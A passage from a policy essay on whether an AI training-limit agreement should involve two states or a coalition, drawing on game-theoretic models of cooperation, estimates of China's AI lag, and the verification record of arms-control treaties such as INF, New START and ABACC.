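Directing retaliation at the cheater alone is even harder. Gilligan distinguishes policies that a state can set separately for each partner, such as tariffs, from those it must set at a single level for all of them, such as its emissions of a pollutant. Frontier training belongs to the second group. If one member of a six-party agreement cheats and another resumes training in response, the added danger also falls on the four members that complied. A two-party agreement has no other members to harm, although the added danger still falls on the rest of the world.

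The retaliating government also endangers itself, because it loses the other side's restraint. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) shows that a threat to end cooperation forever isn't believable even between two states. Once the violation is over, both would do better to resume cooperating, and nothing prevents them from doing so.

Barrett describes a more believable threat, a strategy called Getting-Even. If one state cheats for twenty periods, it must then comply for twenty periods while the other state doesn't. The injured state does better during those periods than it would by forgiving early, so it has no reason to end the punishment early.

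If this approach were applied to AI, a government that trained secretly for three months would have to stop training for three months while its rival trained. That might restore the balance, but both would then have stronger models than the agreement allows. The rival would also need proof that the other government had stopped, and it would need that proof just when it had most reason to distrust the inspections.

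A coalition can respond to a violation in smaller steps, and the compliant members don't have to resume dangerous work. MIRI's draft starts with sanctions, then moves to cyber operations and finally to seizing or disabling hardware. Two rivals could also punish each other with tariffs or export controls, but a state that loses one market can often sell in another, and a coalition can close more of those markets.

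Barrett reports a strong objection to relying on sanctions. Chayes and Chayes observed that treaties rarely authorize sanctions, that members rarely use them, and that they probably don't work when used. Having more possible punishments would help a coalition little if its members never agreed to impose one. Sanctions would also be hardest to use against the United States and China, since so many other countries depend on trade with them.

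### Leaving the punishment to others

In a two-party agreement, the injured government can't leave the response to others, but it also has no backup if it fails to act. Suppose it has a 70 percent chance of responding. In a coalition of six, five governments could respond to a violation by the sixth. If each has only a 22 percent chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 71 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, the combined chance falls to 41 percent.

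A coalition can therefore match a single determined government even if its members often leave enforcement to each other. This calculation favors the coalition, though, because it assumes that the five decide independently and that one response is enough. If China committed a violation, the most important response would probably come from the United States whether or not other countries had joined the agreement, and vice versa. Extra members help most when the main victim hesitates or needs others to enforce a sanction.

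### Why a fourth state stays out

Barrett's model shows how few states may be willing to hold back when each can benefit from the restraint of others. Suppose each state that holds back loses 5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. If z states hold back, each of them gets 2z − 5 and every other state gets 2z. The table shows the results for ten states.

| States that hold back | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each other state |
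|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | none |

An agreement between two states isn't worth having here because each would lose 1, but in an agreement among three, each gains 1. If one of the three left, the other two would each lose 1 by holding back, so they would stop holding back too. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 1, so it stays.

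A fourth state gets 6 outside the agreement and would get 3 by joining, so it stays out. The three members might threaten to end the agreement unless it joins, but each of them gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping, so the fourth state has no reason to believe them. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5, so the stable number is three, whether the world has ten states or two hundred. With ten states, the three members' restraint produces a total gain of 45, out of a possible 150.

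Punishment has the same weakness. If four states cooperate and one cheats, Getting-Even requires the other three to stop holding back while the cheat makes amends. Each of the three would get 2 during that time but 3 if they forgave the cheat at once, so they would rather forgive. A state that expects this can cheat. With three members, the other two would each get 2 for punishing and 1 for forgiving, so they punish.

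Barrett shows that two states can always sustain full cooperation if it benefits both, but that for some problems three cannot. Suppose each state that restrains itself loses 4 units and gives every state, including itself, 3. Two states that both restrain themselves each gain 2 overall, and if either stopped, the other would too. In a world of five such states, two would sign and three would stay out.

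Large agreements are stable in this model only when there is little to gain from them. For example, if there were 150 states, and each one that took part lost 149 units but gave every state, including itself, 1 unit, participants would gain only if all 150 took part. Each would then gain just 1 unit.

Other economists doubt that stable coalitions are small in general. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, notes that real environmental agreements have 25 members on average. In his model, a larger coalition can hold together if its agreement covers emissions but not investment in clean technology. When an expected member stays out, the others sign only a short-term agreement while they wait for it to join. They then invest less, because they expect the next agreement to demand more from whoever has invested most. The lower investment also hurts the state that stayed out, which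 gives it a reason to join.

Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus on small coalitions came from particular numerical forms of the model. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that coalitions can be large if members cooperate only partially. The figure of three therefore illustrates how free-riding works and shouldn't be used to decide how many parties to invite.

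### What changes when states fear falling behind

A state outside Barrett's agreement benefits from the others' restraint without harming them. In an AI race, a state that keeps training while others pause may gain power over them, which can reverse Barrett's result.

Suppose four states can all build frontier AI, with the same costs and benefits as before. If all hold back, each gets 3. If one leaves, the other three would still hold back in Barrett's model, since each still gets 1. But if falling behind also lowers each one's payoff by 4 through lost security, holding back gives them −3, so they resume training and all four states get 0. The state that left then gets 0 instead of 3, so it won't leave if it foresees this.

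Fear of a rival's lead can keep states in an agreement they would otherwise leave to free-ride. It also makes a partial agreement unacceptable, because if one of four rivals never joined, the other three would refuse to hold back. Only states that could take a dangerous lead have this effect, so the number of parties an agreement needs depends on how many such states there are.

Barrett also assumes that every state can see what the others are doing. If they can, a state deterred from leaving an agreement is also deterred from cheating, since leaving altogether is the worst it can do to the others. But a state that trains AI in secret may gain a lead that it could never gain by leaving openly, so even an agreement that no state wants to leave needs inspectors.

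He also treats states as identical, but AI capacity is very unequal. According to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, American firms controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in October 2025, while China had 15 percent and Europe 5 percent. The American and Chinese governments therefore had jurisdiction over the owners of roughly 90 percent of it. Gilligan reports that members of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals were responsible for 82 percent of the world's CFC consumption when it came into force. But leaving out a tenth of capacity is more dangerous for AI, because a tenth of the world's AI chips might be enough to train one catastrophic model, while a tenth of its CFCs can do only a tenth of the damage.

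### Depth against breadth

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave another reason to start small in a 1996 article that Barrett quotes. They argued that states mostly comply with treaties because they avoid "deep" cooperation, meaning commitments that require them to give up a lot. Strict treaties would need expensive enforcement that governments are unwilling or unable to pay for. A high compliance rate may therefore just mean that a treaty requires little.

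In later work, they argued that agreements that start with a few committed members tend to become deeper than those that start with many. Gilligan illustrates the reasoning with eleven states, numbered from the most to the least willing to cooperate. Those that join vote on a single policy for all members, and the middle member's preference wins. If all eleven join, they adopt state six's preferred policy. If only the first five join, they adopt state three's, which is much stricter.

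Gilligan replies that this trade-off arises only when every member must adopt the same policy. If members can accept different obligations, admitting a reluctant state doesn't weaken what the others do, and excluding it only loses its contribution. He notes that the Kyoto Protocol set different emissions targets for the countries it bound.

A ban on training above a certain size looks more like Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's single policy. A government that agreed to stop at 10^24 FLOP would gain little safety if another member could go to 10^27. But most other duties could vary by country. A country with no large data centers might only have to report chip imports and keep its researchers from helping forbidden projects elsewhere. It would also lose little from a strict limit, so it would have little reason to oppose one. The trade-off applies mainly to countries that hope to build frontier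 models themselves.

For AI, the bigger difficulty with starting small is that the states an agreement needs most may be among the least willing to accept limits. An agreement that includes both the United States and China can be no stricter than the more reluctant of them will accept, and in September 2026 President Trump was promising not to slow AI development. The middle powers that Amadori and colleagues want to organize might agree to much stricter limits, but most of the programs they would be restraining don't exist yet.

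### How far behind is everyone else?

MIRI estimated in 2025 that the leaders would keep their lead for about six months under an American pause and a couple of years under a joint US-Chinese halt. These estimates don't cover how long anyone would need to get from the frontier to superintelligence, which the draft says is unclear.

The 2026 figures for China are close to MIRI's. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that in May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It adds that CAISI saw the gap widening, while an independent index showed it fairly steady.

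More recent estimates disagree about how quickly Chinese developers are catching up. The researcher Sebastian Raschka measures a model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on a fixed set of benchmarks. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports his estimate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release and 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicts that tighter controls on chips and distillation will widen the gap to as much as nine months. It also cites a gap of six to seven months between China's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

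| Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|
| Frontier models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| GLM 5.3, autumn 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |

None of the 2026 figures supports Trump's claim of a lead of a year or more, though they all compare released models, and American companies have held some models back. The gap also varies with the skill being tested. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 points on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. That lead means users would prefer the American model in about 56 percent of comparisons.

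The gap in hacking ability was far larger. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests in which the British and American governments gave models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. Leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The parties would therefore rank differently in an agreement concerned mainly with cyberattacks than in one concerned with general ability.

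Washington also may not base its decisions on the measured gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer when asked in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Qian argues that perceived threats matter more than benchmarks and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. An agreement would need to include China on any of these numbers, but a government that always wants a larger lead may never ask it to join.

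Much less is known about who comes third. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that France's Mistral had the only non-Chinese open model in the top 25 of a leaderboard. Mistral is therefore a candidate for third place, but the ranking doesn't measure how many months behind it is.

A lack of hardware might not hold a third developer back for long. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union is planning sites with more than 100,000 each. If those chips only matched the H100, at 10^15 useful operations per second, Jupiter could perform 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of today's largest training runs, in about 48 days, and one of the planned sites could do so in about 12. According to the OECD site's essay, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United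 States and China.

A third developer could also start from a Chinese open-weight model. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. MIRI's estimate of a couple of years could therefore be too long for a developer that improves an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

Whether two parties are enough depends on how long they want to pause. The United States and China may be enough for a pause of a few months. The five-year pause in Plan A would have to include every state that could catch up within five years, or prevent those left out from catching up. MIRI's halt could last for decades, so MIRI wants nearly everyone to join.

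### What states outside the agreement can do

A state outside an agreement can weaken it without coming close to the frontier. For example, MIRI says such a state could hire away researchers, develop more efficient chips and algorithms, or sell cheaper AI services because its companies have no compliance costs. Members also have to pay to monitor that state, which is hardest for small members with few intelligence resources of their own.

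MIRI's proposed agreement would offer members access to AI infrastructure, give poorer members technical help, ban imports of AI services from non-members, and deny them chips. It would also prohibit members' citizens from assisting banned research, even abroad, so a researcher who moved to a non-member state to continue such work would risk arrest.

In Barrett's example where a state loses 5 by restraining itself but gives every state 2, an outsider that joins has a net loss of 3, however many members there already are. A members-only benefit worth more than 3 to each state would therefore bring everyone in. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with doing this for the Montreal Protocol. A small benefit would be enough for a country with no frontier program to give up, but a country with its own chips and a leading AI company would need a much larger one.

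MIRI's case is weakest on the last resort, force. It cites the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear program as a precedent, but several states that might plausibly build frontier AI, including France, Britain and India, have nuclear weapons. Seizing or destroying a data center in one of them could start the kind of war the agreement was meant to prevent.

### The governments that can stop new chips

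The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could restrain outsiders more safely by refusing to supply them. MIRI writes that if a coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art chips. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

Each supplier can block a newcomer's attempt to build a chip industry, since a plant with no lithography machines can't make the most advanced chips even if it has everything else. The coalition can therefore deny chips to an outsider without every supplier cooperating at every step. Counting all new chips is more demanding because inspectors need access to the plants that make the processors, or at least the memory, which means Taiwan or South Korea. Japan makes some of the equipment and materials those plants use, so it could help block a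 new plant but couldn't supply a count of finished chips.

Taiwan is the hardest to include because Beijing regards it as part of China and would not sign a treaty that listed it as a state. Inspections of TSMC's plants would probably need a separate arrangement, perhaps between Washington and Taipei, that Beijing could accept without endorsing.

The governments of supplier countries would also want compensation, because a limit on chip production would reduce the sales of some of their most important companies. They could reasonably ask for money, security guarantees or a say in the limit. The United States and China can restrain their own companies without these governments' help, but they can't reliably keep new chips from everyone else. A bilateral agreement would therefore need at least four other governments to take part in some form if it were to last more than a year or two.

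### Closed, expanding or universal

| Membership | Who could block a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closed to all but two states | Either of the two | Other developers and the chip suppliers remain outside |
| A small core that expands | Each member of the core | Later members accept rules they didn't write |
| Negotiated by all states from the start | Possibly any state | Slow, and likely to settle for a weak limit |

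A closed agreement suits a short pause or a narrow rule that only two states can break. Universal negotiation would include future developers from the beginning, but it would also give governments a say on technical details they have no stake in, while frontier AI kept advancing. A small group that expands seems best for a limit on training, provided it adds the chip suppliers at once and other capable states before they catch up.

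Other states won't necessarily join, however. In Barrett's model, if states decide one after another, the early ones stay out and leave the last few to sign. The United States and China would instead commit first, so other states could hold off joining and still benefit. To prevent this, the two might agree that their limits take full effect only once the suppliers have signed, and lapse if a named group of other states hasn't joined by a certain date.

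Many governments would object to a deal made without them. Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, recalls that the United States itself opposed bilateral and discriminatory arrangements after 1945 because it believed they strengthened the powerful against the weak and led to conflict. A training limit agreed by two states would invite the same complaint, because it would leave those two with the world's strongest models and forbid everyone else to catch up.

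Supporters can answer that small groups needn't replace universal bodies. *New Multilateralism* (2021) describes states that keep negotiating at the United Nations while coordinating much of their policy in smaller, voluntary groups. The two powers could negotiate the limit themselves and then ask the UN to endorse it, which would also suit China's stated wish for a central UN role. But an endorsement wouldn't give other countries any control over the rules.

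This matters for enforcement as well as fairness, because the agreement would need other countries to host inspectors, report chip shipments and join in sanctions. The essay on the OECD's site warns mid-sized economies that a foreign AI provider can restrict or withdraw access at any time. MIRI's main inducement, access to the coalition's computing clusters, would create the same dependence. Its draft would partly address this by letting members keep their own chips in clusters at home, but replacement chips would still come from suppliers that the coalition controlled. A government that feared being cut off might want a vote on the rules before it gave up the chance to build its own models.

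## What arms control between two or a few states shows

Past arms control offers some evidence on whether small agreements work better than large ones. The agreements in the table range from two members to every country in the United Nations. They also differ in how closely anyone checked compliance, which complicates the comparison.

| Agreement | Parties | What it limited | Who checked | What became of it |
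|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 5 | Battle fleets, and the size of ships and guns | Each navy, without inspections | Lapsed in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | More than 180 | All biological weapons | No inspectorate | In force |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 2 at signing | Medium-range land-based missiles, all banned | Inspectors from the other side, until 2001 | US withdrew in 2019 |
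| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Every UN member | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Governments report their own figures | In force |
| ABACC (1991) | 2, later with the IAEA | Use of nuclear material | A joint agency, later also the IAEA | In force |
| START (1991) | 2 at signing | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads assigned to them | Inspectors from the other side | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 2 | Deployed long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | Inspectors from the other side, until 2020 | Expired in February 2026 |

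### Missiles that each side could count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. A total ban is fairly easy to check, because any missile found after the deadline is a violation. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each side's inspectors watched the destruction, kept a permanent post outside one of the other side's missile plants, and could make up to 185 short-notice visits over 13 years. Inspectors of training compute would not have the advantage of a total ban, since the chips would stay legal and only some uses would be forbidden.

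The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. Russia later developed a cruise missile that, according to the United States, broke the ban. American intelligence agencies found the missile without inspectors, and the United States made the accusation public in 2014. Russia denied it. The United States tried talks and minor sanctions for more than four years, then withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. By then, it said, Russia had deployed the missile. The agencies had detected the missile, but nobody had a response that brought Russia back into compliance.

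START, which covered long-range weapons, assigned each type of launcher a fixed number of warheads. Counting launchers therefore gave an upper limit on warheads but not necessarily the true number, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. An AI inspector who counts chips and assumes they all run at full speed similarly gets an upper limit on the compute used. START's successor, New START, limited the warheads each side had actually deployed to 1,550, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers.

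Under New START, the United States and Russia had 45 days to declare their forces, and they updated the figures every six months. Each could make 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). In the first year both used all 18, and they exchanged 1,800 notifications of events such as a heavy bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours (Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing the State Department). The State Department counted 328 inspections in all. Its *New START Treaty Implementation Update* describes the declarations as the main source of information, with inspections to confirm them and satellites as a backup.

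Eighteen visits a year is a small sample. Up to ten of them could go to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads. If one missile in ten had carried too many, inspectors picking ten at random would have had about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one of them in a year, and about an 88 percent chance over two years.

American officials call an arms control treaty "effectively verifiable" if they could detect a significant violation in time to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Nuclear treaties could meet this standard without catching every violation, because with hundreds of missiles on each side, a few extra warheads would have made no difference. If a single hidden AI training run could bring a decisive lead, inspectors would need a better chance of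 detecting a violation than nuclear inspectors had, and they would need to detect it within weeks.

Overall, the verification record is good. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no known major failure in the INF, START and New START inspection systems, which detected the few known attempts at serious violations. However, a violation that nobody found would not appear in this record.

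Inspection rights can be hard to recover once a government gives them up. Under START, American inspectors continuously monitored the plant at Votkinsk that made Russia's mobile missiles. The Bush administration agreed to end the monitoring, and Russia refused to restore it under New START, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Russia instead gave 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could look for it. Satellites can't follow a box of chips the way they can follow a missile to its base, so governments that wanted to track chip production would lose more from a similar concession.

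### How New START ended, and what replaced it

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia barred inspections in August 2022, complaining that it lacked equal access to American sites, and called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission that November. The State Department declared Russia in violation of the treaty in January 2023. Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month, saying he could not allow American inspections while Washington and NATO were helping Ukraine.

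In June 2023 the United States responded in kind by stopping its own notifications and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. It called Russia's suspension "irresponsible and unlawful" (the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*). The US response only reduced what each side knew about the other, although this sort of reciprocity is supposed to sustain small agreements.

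The limits themselves lasted longer, and both governments said they still observed them. In its January 2023 finding, the State Department judged that Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022 and that any earlier excess was not militarily significant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. As far as anyone could tell, the two countries kept to the limits for almost six years without inspections. Each could still watch the other's silos, submarines and bombers from space, and neither had much to gain from a few more warheads. A limit on AI training would be much less likely to last that long without inspections, because satellites can't show what a data center is computing.

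New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump ignored the offer and argued for a new treaty that included China (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026)). China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, called a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate" in 2026 (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)). Russia replied that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

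China thus helped to end New START, a two-party agreement it had never signed. Its arsenal was still smaller than those of the United States and Russia, which each had around 4,000 warheads, but it was growing quickly and no agreement limited it. American officials also objected to Russia's conduct and to the treaty's omission of shorter-range weapons. A US-Chinese limit on AI would face the same kind of pressure from any third developer that was improving fast, perhaps years before that developer reached the frontier.

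Nothing had replaced New START by early December 2026. American and Russian negotiators agreed in Abu Dhabi in February that talks should begin soon, but in late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026)). At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and did not mention negotiating limits (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that the old treaty-based approach can be rebuilt with three nuclear "peers" instead of two.

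### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil have the longest-lived inspection system between two neighbors. Both ran secret nuclear programs under military governments. After civilians took over in the 1980s, the two presidents began visiting each other's enrichment plants, and in 1991 their governments founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The agency keeps accounts of the nuclear material in both countries and sends inspectors from each country to check the other's facilities. The inspectors work for ABACC during these inspections.

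Other countries had little reason to rely on Argentina and Brazil vouching for each other. Under an agreement that took effect in 1994, the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects their nuclear facilities and reaches its own conclusions. Other countries would probably have similar doubts about a US-Chinese inspection system, and there would be no established agency to carry out independent inspections.

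ABACC also offers a good precedent for protecting secrets. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant behind panels, saying it wanted to protect their design. After a dispute, Brazil and the IAEA compromised by keeping much of the machinery out of sight while inspectors measured the uranium going in and out. The network taps proposed for data centers follow the same principle.

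No one has publicly shown that Argentina or Brazil has diverted nuclear material since ABACC began. But their rivalry had already cooled by 1991, neither country had a bomb, and neither thought the other was about to get a decisive lead. ABACC shows that two governments can run a joint inspectorate for more than thirty years, though under far easier conditions than those between the United States and China.

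### Five navies without inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty gave the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy battle fleets in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75. It limited the total tonnage of each fleet, the size of each ship and the caliber of its guns. The five navies relied on attachés, published plans and spies to check compliance. These sources would reveal a battleship before long, but not necessarily its exact weight. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put in at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and the British discovered that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers.

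The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so the five signatories competed by building more of them until three accepted a further limit in 1930. A cap on training compute could similarly push developers toward better algorithms or heavier use of inference.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. The R Street Institute, a think tank that rejects the analogy between tonnage and AI, treats this as a warning about parties leaving an agreement. It argues that the other navies had spent years planning around limits their adversary no longer recognized, so the treaty had only reorganized the competition to favor whichever country was willing to leave.

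The Washington Naval Treaty had some success even though Japan withdrew. Japan had to give two years' notice, which gave the other members time to design new battleships, and the United States had not even built all the ships it was allowed. Japan's economy was also far smaller than America's, so an unlimited race in the 1920s might have left Japan further behind. But the treaty did not keep Japan satisfied enough to stay, and many Japanese officers resented a ratio that limited their navy to three-fifths the size of its rivals' fleets. China similarly refuses nuclear talks with the United States and Russia on the grounds that their arsenals are much larger. An AI agreement that locked in the American lead in chips would invite the same objection from China.

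### Two agreements with nearly everyone in them

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapon but created no inspectorate to check compliance. The Soviet Union began a massive secret program right after signing. Western suspicions grew after a 1979 anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Moscow blamed tainted meat. Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992, by which time it had employed tens of thousands of people. Its discovery brought pressure and some negotiated visits but no penalty under the convention.

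The R Street Institute's other warning is more serious. It says the Biological Weapons Convention constrained the countries that complied, while the Soviet Union used the treaty as cover to build up its arsenal. The evidence for that constraint is weaker than it looks, because the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and probably gave up little that it still wanted. A country that stopped training frontier AI would give up something it wanted very much.

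The Montreal Protocol has even more members and no international inspectors, yet it has worked well. Governments report how much of each controlled chemical they produce, import and export. When Russia and several of its neighbors missed their deadlines in the 1990s, other members responded mainly by giving them money to catch up. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned refrigerant and foaming agent, had been rising for several years, although no government had reported new production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

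The violation was detected because CFC-11 drifts across borders, where anyone with the right instrument can measure it. Training runs release nothing similar into the air. The violators were also apparently companies, which the Chinese government could punish with little harm to itself, whereas the Soviet government was running its own weapons program.

### Rivals testing the same instruments

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US did not ratify the treaty until 1990. The two governments disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Soviets favored seismometers, which can work from thousands of kilometers away. The Reagan administration considered them too imprecise and suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

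Geology caused much of the difficulty. An explosion's seismic magnitude rises by roughly 0.8 for every tenfold increase in yield. But the hard, cold rock beneath the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock beneath Nevada, so the same explosion registered about 0.35 higher. Analysts who applied the Nevada scale to a Soviet test would have overestimated its yield by a factor of

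10^(0.35 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 2.7.

A legal 150-kiloton test would have looked like one of about 410 kilotons. To correct the error, the Americans needed to measure the size of a Soviet explosion directly.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. To measure the yield directly, technicians lowered a cable into the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses recorded how fast it shortened. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the scientists could calculate the yield from this recording. Both sides also recorded the tests on seismometers, so they could compare the two methods.

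Negotiators used the results to write new verification rules, which gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests on site. The treaty finally entered into force in December 1990.

Amodo, the engineering firm building a recomputation pilot, cites the experiment as a model for AI. The comparison is good because power monitors and reruns of a model's answers have the same calibration problem. American and Chinese engineers could run an agreed set of training and inference jobs in one data center in each country, with both sides' instruments attached. They would then know which differences were innocent before either government had to make an accusation.

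A joint test of this kind would still not show whether the instruments can detect cheating. In 1988 neither side tried to distort the cable's measurements. An AI exercise would need a further round in which each side tried to hide training from the other's instruments, but both governments might hesitate to reveal their best methods of hiding it.

### Two readings of the record

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers. Drawing on past cooperation, it argues that verification could widen what the two countries can agree on, since each could promise more if it had better grounds for believing the other. Governments would first have to turn general goals into concrete, checkable claims. The paper discusses three complementary ways of checking them, which it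 calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Natural examples would be inspectors, zero-knowledge proofs and network taps, respectively.

They are cautious about how soon this could happen. Some mechanisms are more mature than others, and finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing, and discussions with public authorities and companies. They also consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust, which the 1988 experiment achieved for nuclear tests.

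Similarly, Baker recommends starting with a limited system whose authority governments can extend quickly, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before allowing them for the long-range missiles that mattered more. Baker also thinks disclosing the location of data centers should be manageable, given that the two countries told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

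In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel and dialogue, a much smaller start than an arms control agreement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, not arms control.

R Street Institute accepts dialogue and a crisis channel but wants Washington to stop there. It argues that a limit nobody can verify binds the honest party and gives a cheating party an advantage. Shih and colleagues could agree with that and still reject the conclusion, because they ask how to make limits verifiable, while R Street Institute assumes that nobody can. R Street Institute also leaves out the INF, START and New START treaties, where inspection worked best.

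For now, R Street Institute is more persuasive than its opponents when it argues against a low limit on training compute with weak inspections, because such an agreement would be too much like the Biological Weapons Convention. Its case against joint tests of monitoring equipment or declarations of large data centers is much weaker, since neither requires a government to stop developing anything.

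Governments may also be unable to improve AI verification by learning from its failures, as they did with nuclear verification, because a first failure might leave no time for a second attempt. In the early decades of nuclear verification, inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared sites, and Iraq came close to a bomb. Governments then strengthened the system. They had the chance because, as Baker notes, every program that inspectors missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

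### Why success may not come from small numbers

The missile treaties did better than the Biological Weapons Convention, which had far more parties and no inspectors. The lack of inspectors seems a likelier explanation than the number of parties. Baker's review covers three kinds of nuclear agreement, and in each the strongest inspection system has had no known major failure. Only one of the three kinds is bilateral. The other two are worldwide: the system against the spread of nuclear weapons and the network for detecting nuclear tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has more than 190 members and a permanent inspectorate, which verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But Syria kept part of its arsenal undeclared, so membership and inspectors were not enough to find everything.

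Governments also tend to limit treaties to things they can already check. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections, so the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspecting. An article in War on the Rocks recommends that anyone designing limits on AI study the episode. The agreement had three original parties and a good record of compliance, but it did not cover the tests that were hardest to verify.

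The missile treaties have a similar bias. They limited large missiles and bombers but left out the thousands of short-range warheads that either side could keep in a storeroom. Coe and Vaynman's theory that inspections often reveal too much would also explain why governments never signed many agreements that might have failed. Anyone who studies only signed treaties will therefore overestimate how well inspections would work on training compute, which is harder to inspect than missiles.

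INF, START and New START involved largely the same two governments, the same officials and sometimes inspections at the same factory, so they are closer to one long experiment than three separate ones. China was not a party to any of them. Its experience of foreign inspectors comes mostly from agreements with wide membership, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, so there is very little precedent on either side for American inspectors working in Chinese facilities without inspectors from other countries.

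## How long a two-party commitment can hold

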